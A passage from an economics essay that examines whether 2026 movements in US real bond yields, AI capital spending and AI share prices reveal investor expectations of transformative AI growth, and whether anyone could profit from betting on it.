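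Another difficulty is that yields fell repeatedly around model releases. If investors knew that new models lowered yields, they would buy bonds in advance and the pattern would disappear. It can persist only if releases keep surprising investors in the same direction, or if investors don't notice it. Over three years, the pattern could reflect a run of similar surprises or a coincidence.

Patterns in how bond yields move around events can also end without warning. Sebastian Hillenbrand found that most of the fall in long-term US yields between 1989 and 2021 happened in three-day windows around Federal Reserve meetings. Christensen and Rudebusch extended his data and found that the pattern no longer held after 2020, when yields rose overall but fell slightly around the meetings. Since a pattern that lasted three decades stopped, three years of AI releases are a weak basis for predicting how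 bonds will react to the next model.

Finally, investors learn about AI from company earnings, research papers, rumours and their own use of the technology, often long before or after a model's release. Suppose this news raises expected growth and pushes yields up by 0.5 percentage points in a year. Five new models released that year fall slightly short of the rumours, and each lowers yields by 0.04 points. AI has still raised yields by 0.3 points over the year, but an event study would show only the five falls. All three samples also end by December 2025, before the bond sell-off of 2026.

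## Is AI behind the rise in real interest rates in 2026?

US real interest rates rose by about one percentage point in 2026. The Ramsey rule predicts a rise if investors come to expect faster growth, so AI is one possible cause. But AI companies and governments were also borrowing heavily, a war had raised the price of oil, and investors had begun to expect the Federal Reserve to raise its own interest rate.

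### How far yields rose

Yields were at their lowest for the year on 27 February, just before the Iran war began. The ten-year TIPS yield was 1.72% that day, according to Convextrade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*. Convextrade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* gives a thirty-year yield of 2.43% for the same day and 2.78% for 27 March. These daily figures are consistent with the Federal Reserve's monthly averages of 2.62% for March and 2.73% for May, published in FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The 2.75% that Halperin quoted on 31 March was therefore about right, though near the top of that month's range.

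On 20 August the Treasury sold thirty-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest since it resumed selling them in 2010 (TipsWatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The monthly average yield on ten-year TIPS rose from 2.18% in June to 2.78% in October (FRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). By 3 December the ten-year yield was 2.95% (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

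Nominal Treasury yields peaked in early October. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) put the highs at 5.34% for the ten-year yield and 5.69% for the thirty-year. The thirty-year yield's highest close was 5.66%, on 5 October, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026).

| US government bond | Early 2026 | August to October | Late November or December |
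|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year TIPS | 1.72% (27 February) | 2.78% (October average) | 2.95% (3 December) |
| Thirty-year TIPS | 2.43% (27 February) | 2.97% (20 August auction) | – |
| Ten-year Treasury | About 4.3% | 5.34% (around 1 October) | 5.08% (3 December) |
| Thirty-year Treasury | 4.63% (27 February) | 5.66% (5 October close) | 5.30% (23 November) |

Higher expected inflation explains little of the rise in yields. The economist Menzie Chinn showed in *Is It Real?* (2026) that most of the rise in the ten-year yield between February and September was in real rates. On 3 December the ordinary ten-year yield was 2.13 percentage points above the TIPS yield, so investors seemed to expect inflation of only about 2.1% a year, even though consumer prices had risen 4.1% in the year to October.

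### Expected growth from AI

Some analysts think real yields rose because investors expect a stronger economy. Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, reports that the five-year Treasury yield rose by 0.72 percentage points in the month to 25 September, and that higher real yields accounted for 0.66 percentage points of the increase. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reports that Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks bond investors may be anticipating higher productivity from AI investment.

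The split makes inflation unlikely to be the main cause, but it doesn't show that growth is, because expected Fed rate rises or a larger term premium would also raise real yields. Phillips also cites low unemployment claims and rising equipment orders, but these are signs of a strong economy in 2026 and aren't evidence of what investors expect for 2040.

According to The News International, strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI and regard inflation and government deficits as the main causes. They think expected productivity growth accounts for about 70% of AI's effect and borrowing by AI companies for about 25%. On these estimates, a one-percentage-point rise in yields would include 0.14 points from expected productivity growth and 0.05 from AI borrowing. These figures are informed judgements, because nobody can observe the parts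 of a yield separately.

ING notes that the ten-year real yield reached 4% during the dot-com boom, compared with about 2.9% at the start of October. Few investors in 2000 expected explosive growth, so today's yield alone is not evidence that they expect it now. The comparison is imprecise, however, because ageing populations and other slow changes may have lowered real rates since then.

Between 27 February and August, the ten-year TIPS yield rose by roughly 0.7 percentage points and the thirty-year yield by roughly 0.5. If investors had only become more confident of a growth take-off at least fifteen years away, the ten-year yield would not have moved. If they had expected a take-off with the same probability of starting each year, both yields would have risen by about the same amount. So if growth expectations caused the rise, investors must have been thinking mostly about the next decade.

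### Borrowing by AI companies

*AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that large technology companies including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. That is a pace of about $350 billion a year. This extra borrowing adds to the demand for savings, which should push yields up.

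The size of this effect depends on whether investors treat AI companies' bonds as a substitute for Treasuries. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that many of these companies have paid a growing premium over Treasury yields since autumn 2025. Investors who see the bonds as different from Treasuries are less likely to sell Treasuries to buy them, so new AI debt should have less effect on Treasury yields.

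The economist Robin Brooks (2026) is sceptical that AI is behind the rise for another reason. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, he finds that US companies as a whole depend far less on borrowing than they did in the technology boom of the early 2000s, whereas government borrowing is large by historical standards. The US government's deficit is about $1.9 trillion a year, more than five times what the technology companies are borrowing. Still, a rise in yields depends on what has changed, and the technology companies are borrowing at more than three times last year's pace.

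Even if AI borrowing did raise yields, that wouldn't show that investors expect transformative AI, because a data-centre boom wouldn't necessarily speed up economic growth. Matt King of Satori Insights, quoted by Robertson, expects real yields to keep rising until they stop the borrowing that has been pushing them up.

### Government deficits

Most finance experts surveyed by the Clark Center in October agreed that worsening government finances had contributed substantially to the rise in long-term yields across advanced economies. Weighted by confidence, 31% strongly agreed and another 50% agreed (Clark Center Forum, *What is Driving Up Yields?*, 2026). Many of them added that deficits weren't the only cause.

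In *Why are yields rising?*, the finance professor Jesper Rangvid (2026) similarly attributes the rise in long-term yields to a larger risk premium on long-term bonds, most likely because investors worry about public debt. Between early 2023 and September 2026, the one-year Treasury yield fell from about 5% to 4%, while the thirty-year yield rose from about 4% to 5%. Rangvid rules out higher expected inflation, since expectations for the next five, ten and thirty years barely changed, and also rejects faster expected growth as an explanation.

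The strength of that argument depends on how well it rules out each alternative. For example, long-term yields would also rise relative to short-term ones if investors expected growth to accelerate in the 2040s. This explanation is less likely for 2026 because the ten-year TIPS yield rose more than the thirty-year yield, but that also counts against a premium that applies mainly to the longest bonds.

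The deficit explanation must also account for why yields rose this year. A deficit of 6% of GDP can keep yields high, but it pushes them higher only if investors come to expect larger deficits or become less willing to finance them. In *The Dalio fallacy*, Lonergan (2026) thinks the debt explanation has almost no support outside the euro area. He puts much more weight on Japan, where the economy hardly grew in yen terms between the late 1990s and 2021 but has since grown by more than 3% a year. Thirty-year Japanese yields have risen to 4%, and most of the recent peaks in yields worldwide coincided with faster selling of Japanese bonds.

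The rise was international. Rangvid calculates that ten-year yields in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan rose by an average of one percentage point between late February and September. Al Cattermole of Mirabaud Asset Management told Robertson that in Europe, spending on defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more than AI. American AI borrowing could still have raised European yields somewhat, because investors can move money between countries.

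### Monetary policy

The war raised oil prices and inflation, which gave central banks a reason to raise interest rates. Rangvid thinks this explains part of the rise, but by September yields were much higher than in spring even though oil was cheaper. Investors have come to expect higher short-term rates. The two-year Treasury yield was 4.86% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). Knightley, Garvey and Turner expected the Fed to raise its rate by a quarter of a point in December and signal at least one more rise for 2027 (*Fed to return to hiking and signal more for 2027*, 2026).

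If investors expect the short-term real rate to be one percentage point higher for three years, the ten-year yield rises by about 0.3 points and the thirty-year yield by 0.1. Expected Fed policy could therefore account for a good part of the rise in ten-year yields. For the thirty-year yield to have risen as much as it has, investors must also expect higher rates long after the current inflation has passed, or want a larger premium for holding long-term bonds.

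AI might permanently raise interest rates by raising r*, the natural rate of interest. Federal Reserve officials disagree about how AI will affect rates. In February Michael Barr said that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates", according to The Star's *Fed sees AI lifting neutral interest rate* (2026). Earlier that month the vice-chair, Philip Jefferson, argued that a lasting rise in productivity growth would probably raise the natural rate, at least temporarily.

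Kevin Warsh, who has since become chair, disagrees and thinks AI will hold down inflation, leaving room for lower policy rates, according to *From AI productivity to disinflation* (Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im, 2026). Other officials doubt that this will happen soon enough. Several see clearer evidence of AI investment raising demand for workers and equipment than of it raising productivity, according to *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (Axios, 2026).

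Warsh often cites the 1990s, when the Fed let a productivity boom run without raising rates. According to MNI's *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates*, Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee replies that officials at the time were asking whether they could put off raising rates, not whether they should cut them.

The two sides are partly discussing different things, because AI could both lower inflation and raise r*. Suppose r* is 1% and the Fed wants inflation of 2%, so the neutral policy rate is 3%, but the Fed is holding its rate at 4% to bring inflation down. If AI brought inflation down to 2%, the Fed could cut to 3%. If AI also raised r* to 2%, the neutral rate would be 4% and the Fed would have no reason to cut. Long-term real yields depend on r*, so Barr's and Jefferson's argument matters more for them than Warsh's. PIMCO disagrees with Barr and Jefferson about r* itself,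 because it expects worried workers to save more.

None of these officials was trying to explain the 2026 rise. Barr and Jefferson spoke before it began, and they argued mainly from economic theory.

### Two falls in AI share prices

If AI has pushed yields up, bad news for AI companies should bring them down. Brooks applied this test in early November, when AI shares fell after the midterm elections because investors feared tighter rules on data centres. He looked at the 10y10y forward rate, which is the yield for the ten years that begin ten years from now. For example, if a ten-year bond yields 5% and a twenty-year bond yields 5.5%, the forward rate is about 6%. Two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the forward rate did not. Brooks concluded that long-term yields are high because of deficits, not AI.

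The forward rate is a sensible choice because the Fed's next few decisions hardly affect it. For the same reason, it would exclude most of the effect of a data-centre boom lasting only a few years. Such a boom would mainly raise yields on bonds of up to ten years, and the ten-year yield did fall. The test also can't show that deficits are the cause, because the forward rate would have held equally steady if Japan or fear of future inflation were responsible.

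The election that week may also have changed investors' forecasts of deficits. On 6 November, the government reported 165,000 new jobs, when forecasters had expected 70,000, and the two-year yield rose by 0.05 percentage points that day. Brooks expected a smaller response if US growth depended heavily on AI, but one day's response to a jobs report is very weak evidence.

The expected effect was also small compared with ordinary price movements. Suppose AI had added 0.2 points to the thirty-year yield, as ING's estimate implies for a one-point rise, and the sell-off reversed a quarter of that. The yield would fall by 0.05 points. If yields move by 0.06 points on a typical day, they move by about 0.13 in a typical week, so a fall of 0.05 would be indistinguishable from normal movement. The thirty-year yield did fall by about 0.05 points that week, according to the figures in Morningstar's *30-Year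 Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026), and then rose by 0.22 the next week.

Three weeks earlier, yields had fallen much further during another AI scare, with the ten-year yield dropping from above 5.3% to 5.10% within days. On 15 October, the ten-year and thirty-year yields fell by 0.09 and 0.10 percentage points, despite two reports of higher-than-expected inflation. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had fallen below 80 cents on the dollar that week. The research firm Gartner estimated that data-centre operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to earn healthy returns, but would get only $3.6 trillion. Yardeni (2026) inferred in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* that investors had cut their growth forecasts, and that strong expected growth had caused much of the earlier rise in yields.

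Yardeni's conclusion is no more reliable than Brooks's. Investors often buy government bonds when shares look risky, which lowers yields regardless of what had raised them. The Clark Center's columnist described the October fall as partly a flight into bonds. The October and November weeks support opposite conclusions, so neither proves whether AI raised yields.

One week of market data could still rule out an extreme view, such as that AI caused a full one-percentage-point rise in long-term yields. If it had, and the November sell-off had halved the growth investors expected from AI, yields should have fallen by about half a point that week. They fell by a tenth of that. But nobody knows how much the sell-off changed expectations of growth rather than of technology companies' profits.

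### What would a one-point rise imply about explosive growth?

The thirty-year bond in the earlier example is worth $407 if growth stays at 2% and $6 if growth is certain to jump to 30% in year 15. A one-point rise in its yield, from 3% to 4%, lowers its price to $301. If the chance of explosive growth caused the whole rise, that chance p must satisfy

407(1 – p) + 6p = 301

which gives p = 26%. If AI caused only a fifth of the rise, as ING estimates, the price falls to $383 and the implied chance is 6%. Counting only the part that ING attributes to expected productivity lowers it to 4%.

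These figures depend heavily on how fast the economy would grow after year 15:

| Rise in yield due to expected growth | Chance of 30% growth | Chance of 10% growth | Chance of 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 26% | 37% | 72% |
| 0.2 points | 6% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.14 points | 4% | 6% | 11% |

The same one-point rise could therefore mean that investors see a one-in-four chance of explosive growth or that they think a moderate acceleration is likely, and we can't tell which from bond prices.

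The estimate depends more on investors' initial beliefs than on their risk aversion. Lowering γ, the risk-aversion parameter, from 1 to 0.53 raises the estimated probability of a jump from 26% to 29%. But the calculation assumes that investors previously saw no chance of a jump. If they had already put the probability at 10%, a one-point rise in real rates would take it to about 34%.

The thirty-year TIPS yield had also risen by less than one point by August. Its rise of 0.54 points implies a 15% chance of explosive growth if AI expectations caused all of it, and a 3% chance if they caused a fifth. The ten-year TIPS yield rose even more, so a jump in year 15 can't fully explain the rise in yields.

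The calculation also assumes that expected growth raises interest rates. In Maresca's 2026 model, expected growth lowers them, and Christensen and Rudebusch found that estimates of r* fell around AI releases. If AI had lowered the thirty-year yield by 0.2 points, a one-point rise would mean that other causes had added 1.2 points, and we could infer nothing from the rise about the chance of explosive growth.

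## How much growth do AI investment and valuations imply?

Bond prices leave investors' growth expectations unclear, but spending on data centres provides separate evidence, because the companies that build them lose money if demand for AI disappoints. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people expect from what they choose to pay for. If AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and investors require a 15% return, each $100 of equipment must earn $40 a year to be worth buying. A company that buys it presumably expects to earn at least that much.

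### The productivity jump that would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter apply this reasoning to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which account for most spending on AI infrastructure.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, $ billions | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | – | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

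The 2026 forecast, made in June, now looks slightly low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies other than Oracle spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter. They expected to spend $720–740 billion over the year, compared with $690 billion in Wachter and Wachter's figures. The 2027 estimate is much less certain. No company had given formal guidance for that year, so Wachter and Wachter based the estimate on leases, customer contracts and recent trends.

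In their model, AI occasionally becomes much more productive in a sudden jump, which they call a rare boom. If productivity is multiplied by m, companies want m times as much equipment. Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced equipment that had worn out. With a quarter wearing out each year, the companies must have owned 155/0.25, or $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion, which has to cover one year's wear on the old stock, the expansion itself, and three years' wear on the larger stock:

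620 × [0.25 + (m – 1) + 0.75m] = 2,452

This gives m = 2.7, so the spending makes sense if AI has become 2.7 times as productive. If the jump were smaller, the last data centres built would lose money. The return investors require doesn't appear in the equation because, if it stays the same, it affects the desired amount of equipment equally before and after the jump.

Some of the 2022 spending went on warehouses and offices, but this hardly changes the implied growth of the whole economy. If only half of the spending was for AI, and the other half continued unchanged, the implied jump would be 4.4-fold in a sector half the size, which would add the same amount of output.

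### From the AI sector to the whole economy

The AI sector starts at about 3% of output in the model, so nearly tripling it adds only about 5% to GDP by 2030. That is still roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Wachter and Wachter then add a 50% chance of another equally large jump in 2029, and the same chance again in 2030.

| Scenario | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | Added growth per year | AI share of output |
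|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (no further jumps) | 25% | 5.4% | 0.8 points | 8% |
| Transformative (one more) | 50% | 19.7% | 2.6 points | 19% |
| Singularity (two more) | 25% | 58.2% | 6.8 points | 39% |

Only the first row comes from investment data, so companies' spending doesn't show that they expect the second or third. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probability because it reflects maximum uncertainty about whether a jump happens, and because the resulting range fits the wide spread of industry forecasts. Even the singularity scenario falls far short of explosive growth.

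Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate growth after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500's dividend yield was about 1.1%. They assume that investors require a real return of about 8%, which is the 2.7% thirty-year TIPS yield plus a 5-point equity premium, rounded up. Subtracting the dividend yield from that return implies that investors expect real dividend growth of about 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump would produce that expected growth in the AI sector, and in the whole economy once AI dominates it.

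This step is much weaker than the calculation from investment. Nobody observes the equity premium directly, and a premium of 3 percentage points would cut the implied growth to less than 5%. Including share buybacks would also lower the implied growth, because they give shareholders money that the dividend yield leaves out. The calculation also treats dividends from the whole stock market as if they came from the AI sector. AI shares could also be expensive because people want insurance against being displaced by AI, as in Chen's model.

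The range of outcomes is wide even if the model is right. In the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30% to GDP by 2050, with an 80% chance that the gain is between 5% and 58%. In the singularity scenario, the average is 231% and the range is 58% to 440%.

### When optimism pays for its own justification

So far, this section has assumed that companies' expectations drive investment but aren't affected by it. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, investment also affects expectations, because it changes the economy that later determines what the equipment is worth.

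In Caballero's model, an economy can settle with little AI equipment and high interest rates, or with a lot of equipment and low rates. The equipment moves income from workers to its owners, whose extra saving lowers the interest rate. Suppose a piece of equipment costs $100, loses $10 of value a year and earns $13 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, owning it costs $15 a year, so nobody builds it. At 2%, owning it costs $12, so building it is profitable, but the rate falls that low only if a lot of AI equipment already exists.

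High share prices can move the economy from low to high investment. If investors value a data centre at $120 when it costs $100 to build, companies build more data centres. In the May 2026 version of the paper, this optimism can be rational because investors bring about the high-investment economy when they all expect it. But if they lose confidence partway, prices fall, companies stop building, equipment wears out and the pessimism proves correct.

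In the July revision, Caballero now finds that rational investors would never leave the low-investment economy, so leaving it requires them to overestimate returns for a while. If they discover their mistake before companies have built enough equipment, the economy returns to low investment. Once companies have built enough, discovering the mistake lowers share prices, but the equipment remains worth keeping. Investors can therefore lose money on a technology that works, while workers end up with higher wages but a smaller share of total income.

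The model could help explain why yields might stay low despite fast growth. It contains no risk, so it doesn't separate safe bonds from shares, but owners who put part of their extra savings into Treasuries would push Treasury yields down. In the model, the interest rate rises during the boom, because construction competes for savings, and falls only later. If investors expected short-term rates to be one point higher for five years and one point lower for the following 25, the thirty-year yield should already be about 0.7 points lower. But the yield rose in 2026. Investors may expect the low rates to come much later, or other causes may have outweighed their effect.

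Caballero calls his paper "a possibility argument" and doesn't claim to show that the economy is on this path. But if he is right that investors can be temporarily too optimistic about a productive technology, heavy spending shows what companies believe but doesn't prove them correct.

### Railways and fibre-optic cables

The AI boom is large even by the standards of famous investment booms. Caballero cites estimates by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of average yearly investment in five of them:

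| Investment boom | Average share of US GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Railways | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% |
| Telecommunications and fibre | 0.8% |
| AI, 2026–2032 (projected) | 2.8% |

The AI figure includes announced and planned projects worth $8.2 trillion, some of which companies may never build. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, according to Wachter and Wachter. The five technology companies' spending is well above that level this year, although some of it is outside the United States.

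American railways grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. More than 60% of that peak mileage is now gone, mostly because cars and motorways replaced trains decades later. Wachter and Wachter conclude that a boom can build too much and still reflect a real gain in productivity. The telecommunications boom is a less encouraging precedent, because companies laid far more fibre than customers would need any time soon.

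US GDP per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, or 1.7% a year, during one of the largest investment booms in history. That growth rate would look ordinary today, so the scale of AI spending is not in itself evidence of explosive growth.

AI equipment also loses value much faster than railway track. If it loses 25% of its value each year, 6% is left after ten years, compared with 74% for something that loses 3% a year. An AI boom that ended early would therefore leave less behind. Caballero also finds that fast obsolescence can make the high-investment economy impossible to sustain.

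### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

Investors' confidence in AI companies dropped sharply this autumn. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 47.5% of its value between its record on 6 October and 20 November, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). The Nasdaq fell 17.9% and the S&P 500 fell 11.6%. On 20 November alone, Nvidia fell 14%, and Anthropic lost 8.5% on its first full day of trading.

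*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the early-November fall to midterm voters' support for limits on data centres. Bomey also listed doubts about whether AI spending could last, tighter credit, possible export controls and a reported investigation into Nvidia's accounting. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also resigned, but was back in the job by the end of the month. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) quoted David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management, who saw "a lot of technology doubts".

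Several of these reasons have little to do with long-run economic growth. A change of chief executive or an accounting investigation can halve one company's share price without changing GDP forecasts. Nvidia had just raised its revenue forecast for 2027, and in the same weeks AI forecasters moved their predicted dates for advanced AI earlier. *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades* (Bomey, 2026) reports that AI shares fell again on 25 November despite signs of a strong economy. The fall is better evidence of doubt about AI companies' profits than of lower expected economic growth.

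Shares then recovered part of their losses. By 1 December the S&P 500 was 5.3% below its October record and Nvidia was about 34% below its own, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026).

The sell-off would matter more for growth if companies responded by building less, as they do in Caballero's model. The latest spending plans predate the worst of the fall. If the five companies held 2027 spending at the $755 billion forecast for 2026, Wachter and Wachter's method would imply a 2.4-fold jump in AI productivity instead of a 2.7-fold one, and would add about 4.4% to GDP instead of 5.4%.

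### Why do bond yields seem to imply less growth?

The conflict between AI investment and bond yields is smaller than it looks. If people's spending rises in line with GDP and γ is 1, a guaranteed 5.4% gain in GDP by 2030 would raise the ten-year real yield by about 0.5 percentage points and the thirty-year yield by less than 0.2. Today's yields could easily include effects of that size. Adding the chance of further jumps raises the effects to about 2.1 and 0.7 points, which is harder to reconcile with a ten-year TIPS yield of 2.95%, though not impossible. Bond yields conflict more clearly with the 7% long-run growth that Wachter and Wachter infer from share prices. If that growth were certain, the Ramsey rule would put the safe rate at about 8%.

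Their own answer is that the growth is very uncertain. In their model, risk aversion can vary while people's wish to smooth consumption stays fixed. Once AI dominates the economy, the chance of a jump raises the expected return on shares by 3.7 percentage points, and risk aversion determines how much of that increase also applies to safe bonds.

| Risk aversion | Rise in the safe rate | Rise in the equity premium |
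|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 6 | 0.1 points | 3.6 points |

A jump comes in only one year in 25 on average, and a safe payment keeps its value in the other 24, so cautious savers accept a low rate on bonds. Faster growth would also make government debt safer, which Wachter and Wachter think could take another 0.2–0.4 percentage points off Treasury yields. This is the most complete of the explanations, because the same beliefs produce both high investment and low rates. But it isn't evidence that investors hold those beliefs, and Wachter and Wachter admit that most models of this kind fit the historical data poorly in some respects.

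Data-centre spending and bond yields also depend on different people. A few executives choose how much to spend on data centres, while pension funds, banks and foreign governments buy Treasuries. If the executives are more optimistic than bond investors, spending can rise sharply without much change in yields. But disagreement between these groups can't explain why many large investors who own both bonds and technology shares were paying record prices for the shares until October.

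AI companies could also make large profits without much growth in the wider economy. If equipment must earn $40 a year for every $100 invested, this year's $755 billion of investment must earn about $300 billion a year, or 1% of US GDP. If a firm replaces $100 of labour with a $90 AI service, the AI company gains $90 of revenue, but the economy gains only what the displaced workers produce elsewhere. Wachter and Wachter hold the rest of the economy's output fixed, so all of the AI sector's extra output counts as growth in their model. That overstates growth if AI companies mainly take business from others, and understates it if AI makes other industries more productive.

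Companies may also be spending to beat each other. If five companies each think they have a 40% chance of winning a market worth $500 billion to a single winner, each would be willing to spend up to $200 billion. Together they could spend $1 trillion on a prize worth half that. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating their calculation for each company separately, and find implied jumps in productivity from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle. This shows that each company expects a lot, but the overall estimate could still be too high, since the companies could all be counting on the same customers. Competition could also make the estimate too low, because a company protecting a monopoly might build less than its beliefs about AI would justify.

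The remaining possibility is that the technology companies or bond investors are wrong. If the companies are wrong, Wachter and Wachter write, the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) adds that the companies would risk bankruptcy. Bond investors could be wrong, but the spending data alone give little reason to think so, because the growth needed to justify the data centres is modest enough to be consistent with today's yields.

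## If markets underrate fast AI progress, can anyone profit from it?

The efficient market hypothesis predicts that investors will sell overpriced long-term bonds until the mispricing disappears. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish relied on this in their 2023 essay. They estimated that if transformative AI were close, investors could easily make $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone, and professionals are unlikely to pass up that much profit.

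Critics replied that prices reflect only what traders have thought about, and that few bond traders had ever considered the probability of transformative AI. One commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a companion piece by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, added that nobody gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Trevor Chow, posting as tmychow, answered that this kind of objection "proves too much", because it would rule out every bet against a market, since everyone who makes one thinks other people have missed something. But a mispricing disappears only if the people who notice it can profit from it and will be able to use the money.

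### Three trades and a 162% return

The simplest trade is to borrow for a long time at a fixed rate. Someone with a new $300,000 thirty-year mortgage at 6% pays about $1,800 a month. If rates then rose to 12%, those payments would be worth $175,000. The borrower would gain $125,000, provided they had kept $300,000 in short-term deposits instead of paying for the house outright.

A bolder investor can short long-term bonds, which means borrowing bonds, selling them and buying them back later. The trade makes money if yields rise enough in the meantime to cover its costs. The third option is to buy shares in AI companies and chipmakers.

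Chow and his co-authors illustrated the bond trade with TTT, a fund that shorts long-term Treasuries for its investors and aims to gain three times what the bonds lose. Those bonds had a duration of 18 years, so each percentage-point rise in yields lowers their price by about 18%. In the essay's model, AI raised the thirty-year rate by about three points. The bonds would therefore lose 3 × 18%, or 54%, and the fund would gain three times that, or 162%.

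That 162% return has no specified time frame. It would be spectacular in one year, but over ten years it comes to about 10% a year, which one commenter noted was roughly what ordinary share funds had been earning. The commenter also pointed out that TTT had lost about 85% over the previous decade. If a 162% gain and an 80% loss were equally likely, the average result after ten years would be a gain of 41%, or 3.5% a year.

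Waiting is expensive because the fund resets its bet every day. If bonds rise by 1% one day and return to their old price the next, the fund loses 3% and then gains 2.97%, which leaves it down 0.12%. Over a year of such days, it would lose 14% even though bond prices ended where they started. If yields rose steadily instead, the daily reset would push the gain above 162%.

The thirty-year TIPS yield did eventually rise, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.97% in August 2026, enough to lower the price of a fund with a duration of 20 years by about a quarter. But ING attributes only about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, so most of short sellers' profit probably came from other causes.

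Another forum member, who had earlier recommended chip shares, replied that Nvidia had risen by about 161% in less than a year. An investor could have earned that without borrowing. Nvidia is a favourable example because the commenter picked it after the rise, but tmychow accepts the general point that shares may be a good way to bet on short timelines even if they are a poor way to forecast them.

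### What would the winnings be worth?

The main objection to all three trades is that they pay out when money no longer matters. One critic imagined a machine that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. By then its owner would be either dead or so rich that $100 makes no difference. Nobody would pay for the machine the day before, except in the hope of selling it to someone else, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. If this argument is right, investors who expect transformative AI have no reason to bet on it, and prices needn't reflect their beliefs.

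How much the winnings are worth depends on how rich the investor would be without them. Take someone who spends $50,000 a year and sees an even chance of a boom that would raise this to $250,000. A bet would double their wealth in the boom, so they could spend $500,000. With γ = 2, the value of yearly spending C is proportional to –1/C, so the most they would sacrifice if the boom never came is the amount L for which

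1/250,000 – 1/500,000 = 1/(50,000 – L) – 1/50,000

This gives L = $4,545, so they would turn down a bet at even odds that paid $250,000 a year if they won and cost $5,000 a year if they lost. With γ = 1 they would risk $25,000, and with γ = 3 only about $730. If AI killed everyone, the winnings would be worth nothing at any γ.

The objection is much weaker for people whom AI would make poorer. Suppose AI instead halved this person's spending to $25,000 and the bet restored it to $50,000. They would risk $25,000 a year to gain $25,000, whatever their γ. With γ = 2, someone whose income AI didn't affect would risk only $12,500 for the same gain. Chen bases his explanation of high AI share prices on investors who face this kind of loss. In Maresca's 2025 model, wealth held before AI arrives determines a household's share of the income afterwards, so winnings matter in that model too. Some donors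 may also find that money does more good in a boom.

In *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, Eden, Mowshowitz and colleagues (2023) suggest looking for investments that pay off in futures where wealth still matters, and worrying less about other futures. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) This is sensible, but it means that an investor who puts a 50% chance on transformative AI may want to bet as if the chance were much lower.

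### Betting on a change of opinion

Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* explains that investors make money when the market comes to share their view, so a bet on transformative AI can also pay out before it arrives. In the earlier example, a thirty-year bond cost $407 when nobody expected explosive growth and $326 when investors gave it a 20% chance. Someone who shorted the bond at $407 would make $81 as soon as opinion changed, and could spend it while the economy was still growing by 2% a year.

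The bet therefore depends on when other people change their minds. tmychow recommends shorting Treasuries only to people who think the market will recognise what is coming well before it happens. The critic with the $100 machine doubted that it would, because interest rates would rise only after tens of millions of people had decided to save less. That condition is too strict, because if professional investors all decided that bonds were worth less, the price would fall at once, even before households spent more. But if investors changed their minds only a week before AI transformed the economy, the profit would come too late to be much use.

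AI shares are less exposed to this problem because they can rise with ordinary sales. Nvidia's shareholders made money from demand for chips, and most buyers of its shares didn't need to expect explosive growth.

### Being right too early

Investors who borrow to bet on fast AI progress can lose everything before they turn out to be right. Someone with $100 who borrows another $300 can buy $400 of shares, and a 25% fall then wipes out their own money. Before the loss gets that large, lenders make a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral, and sell the shares if the borrower can't provide it.

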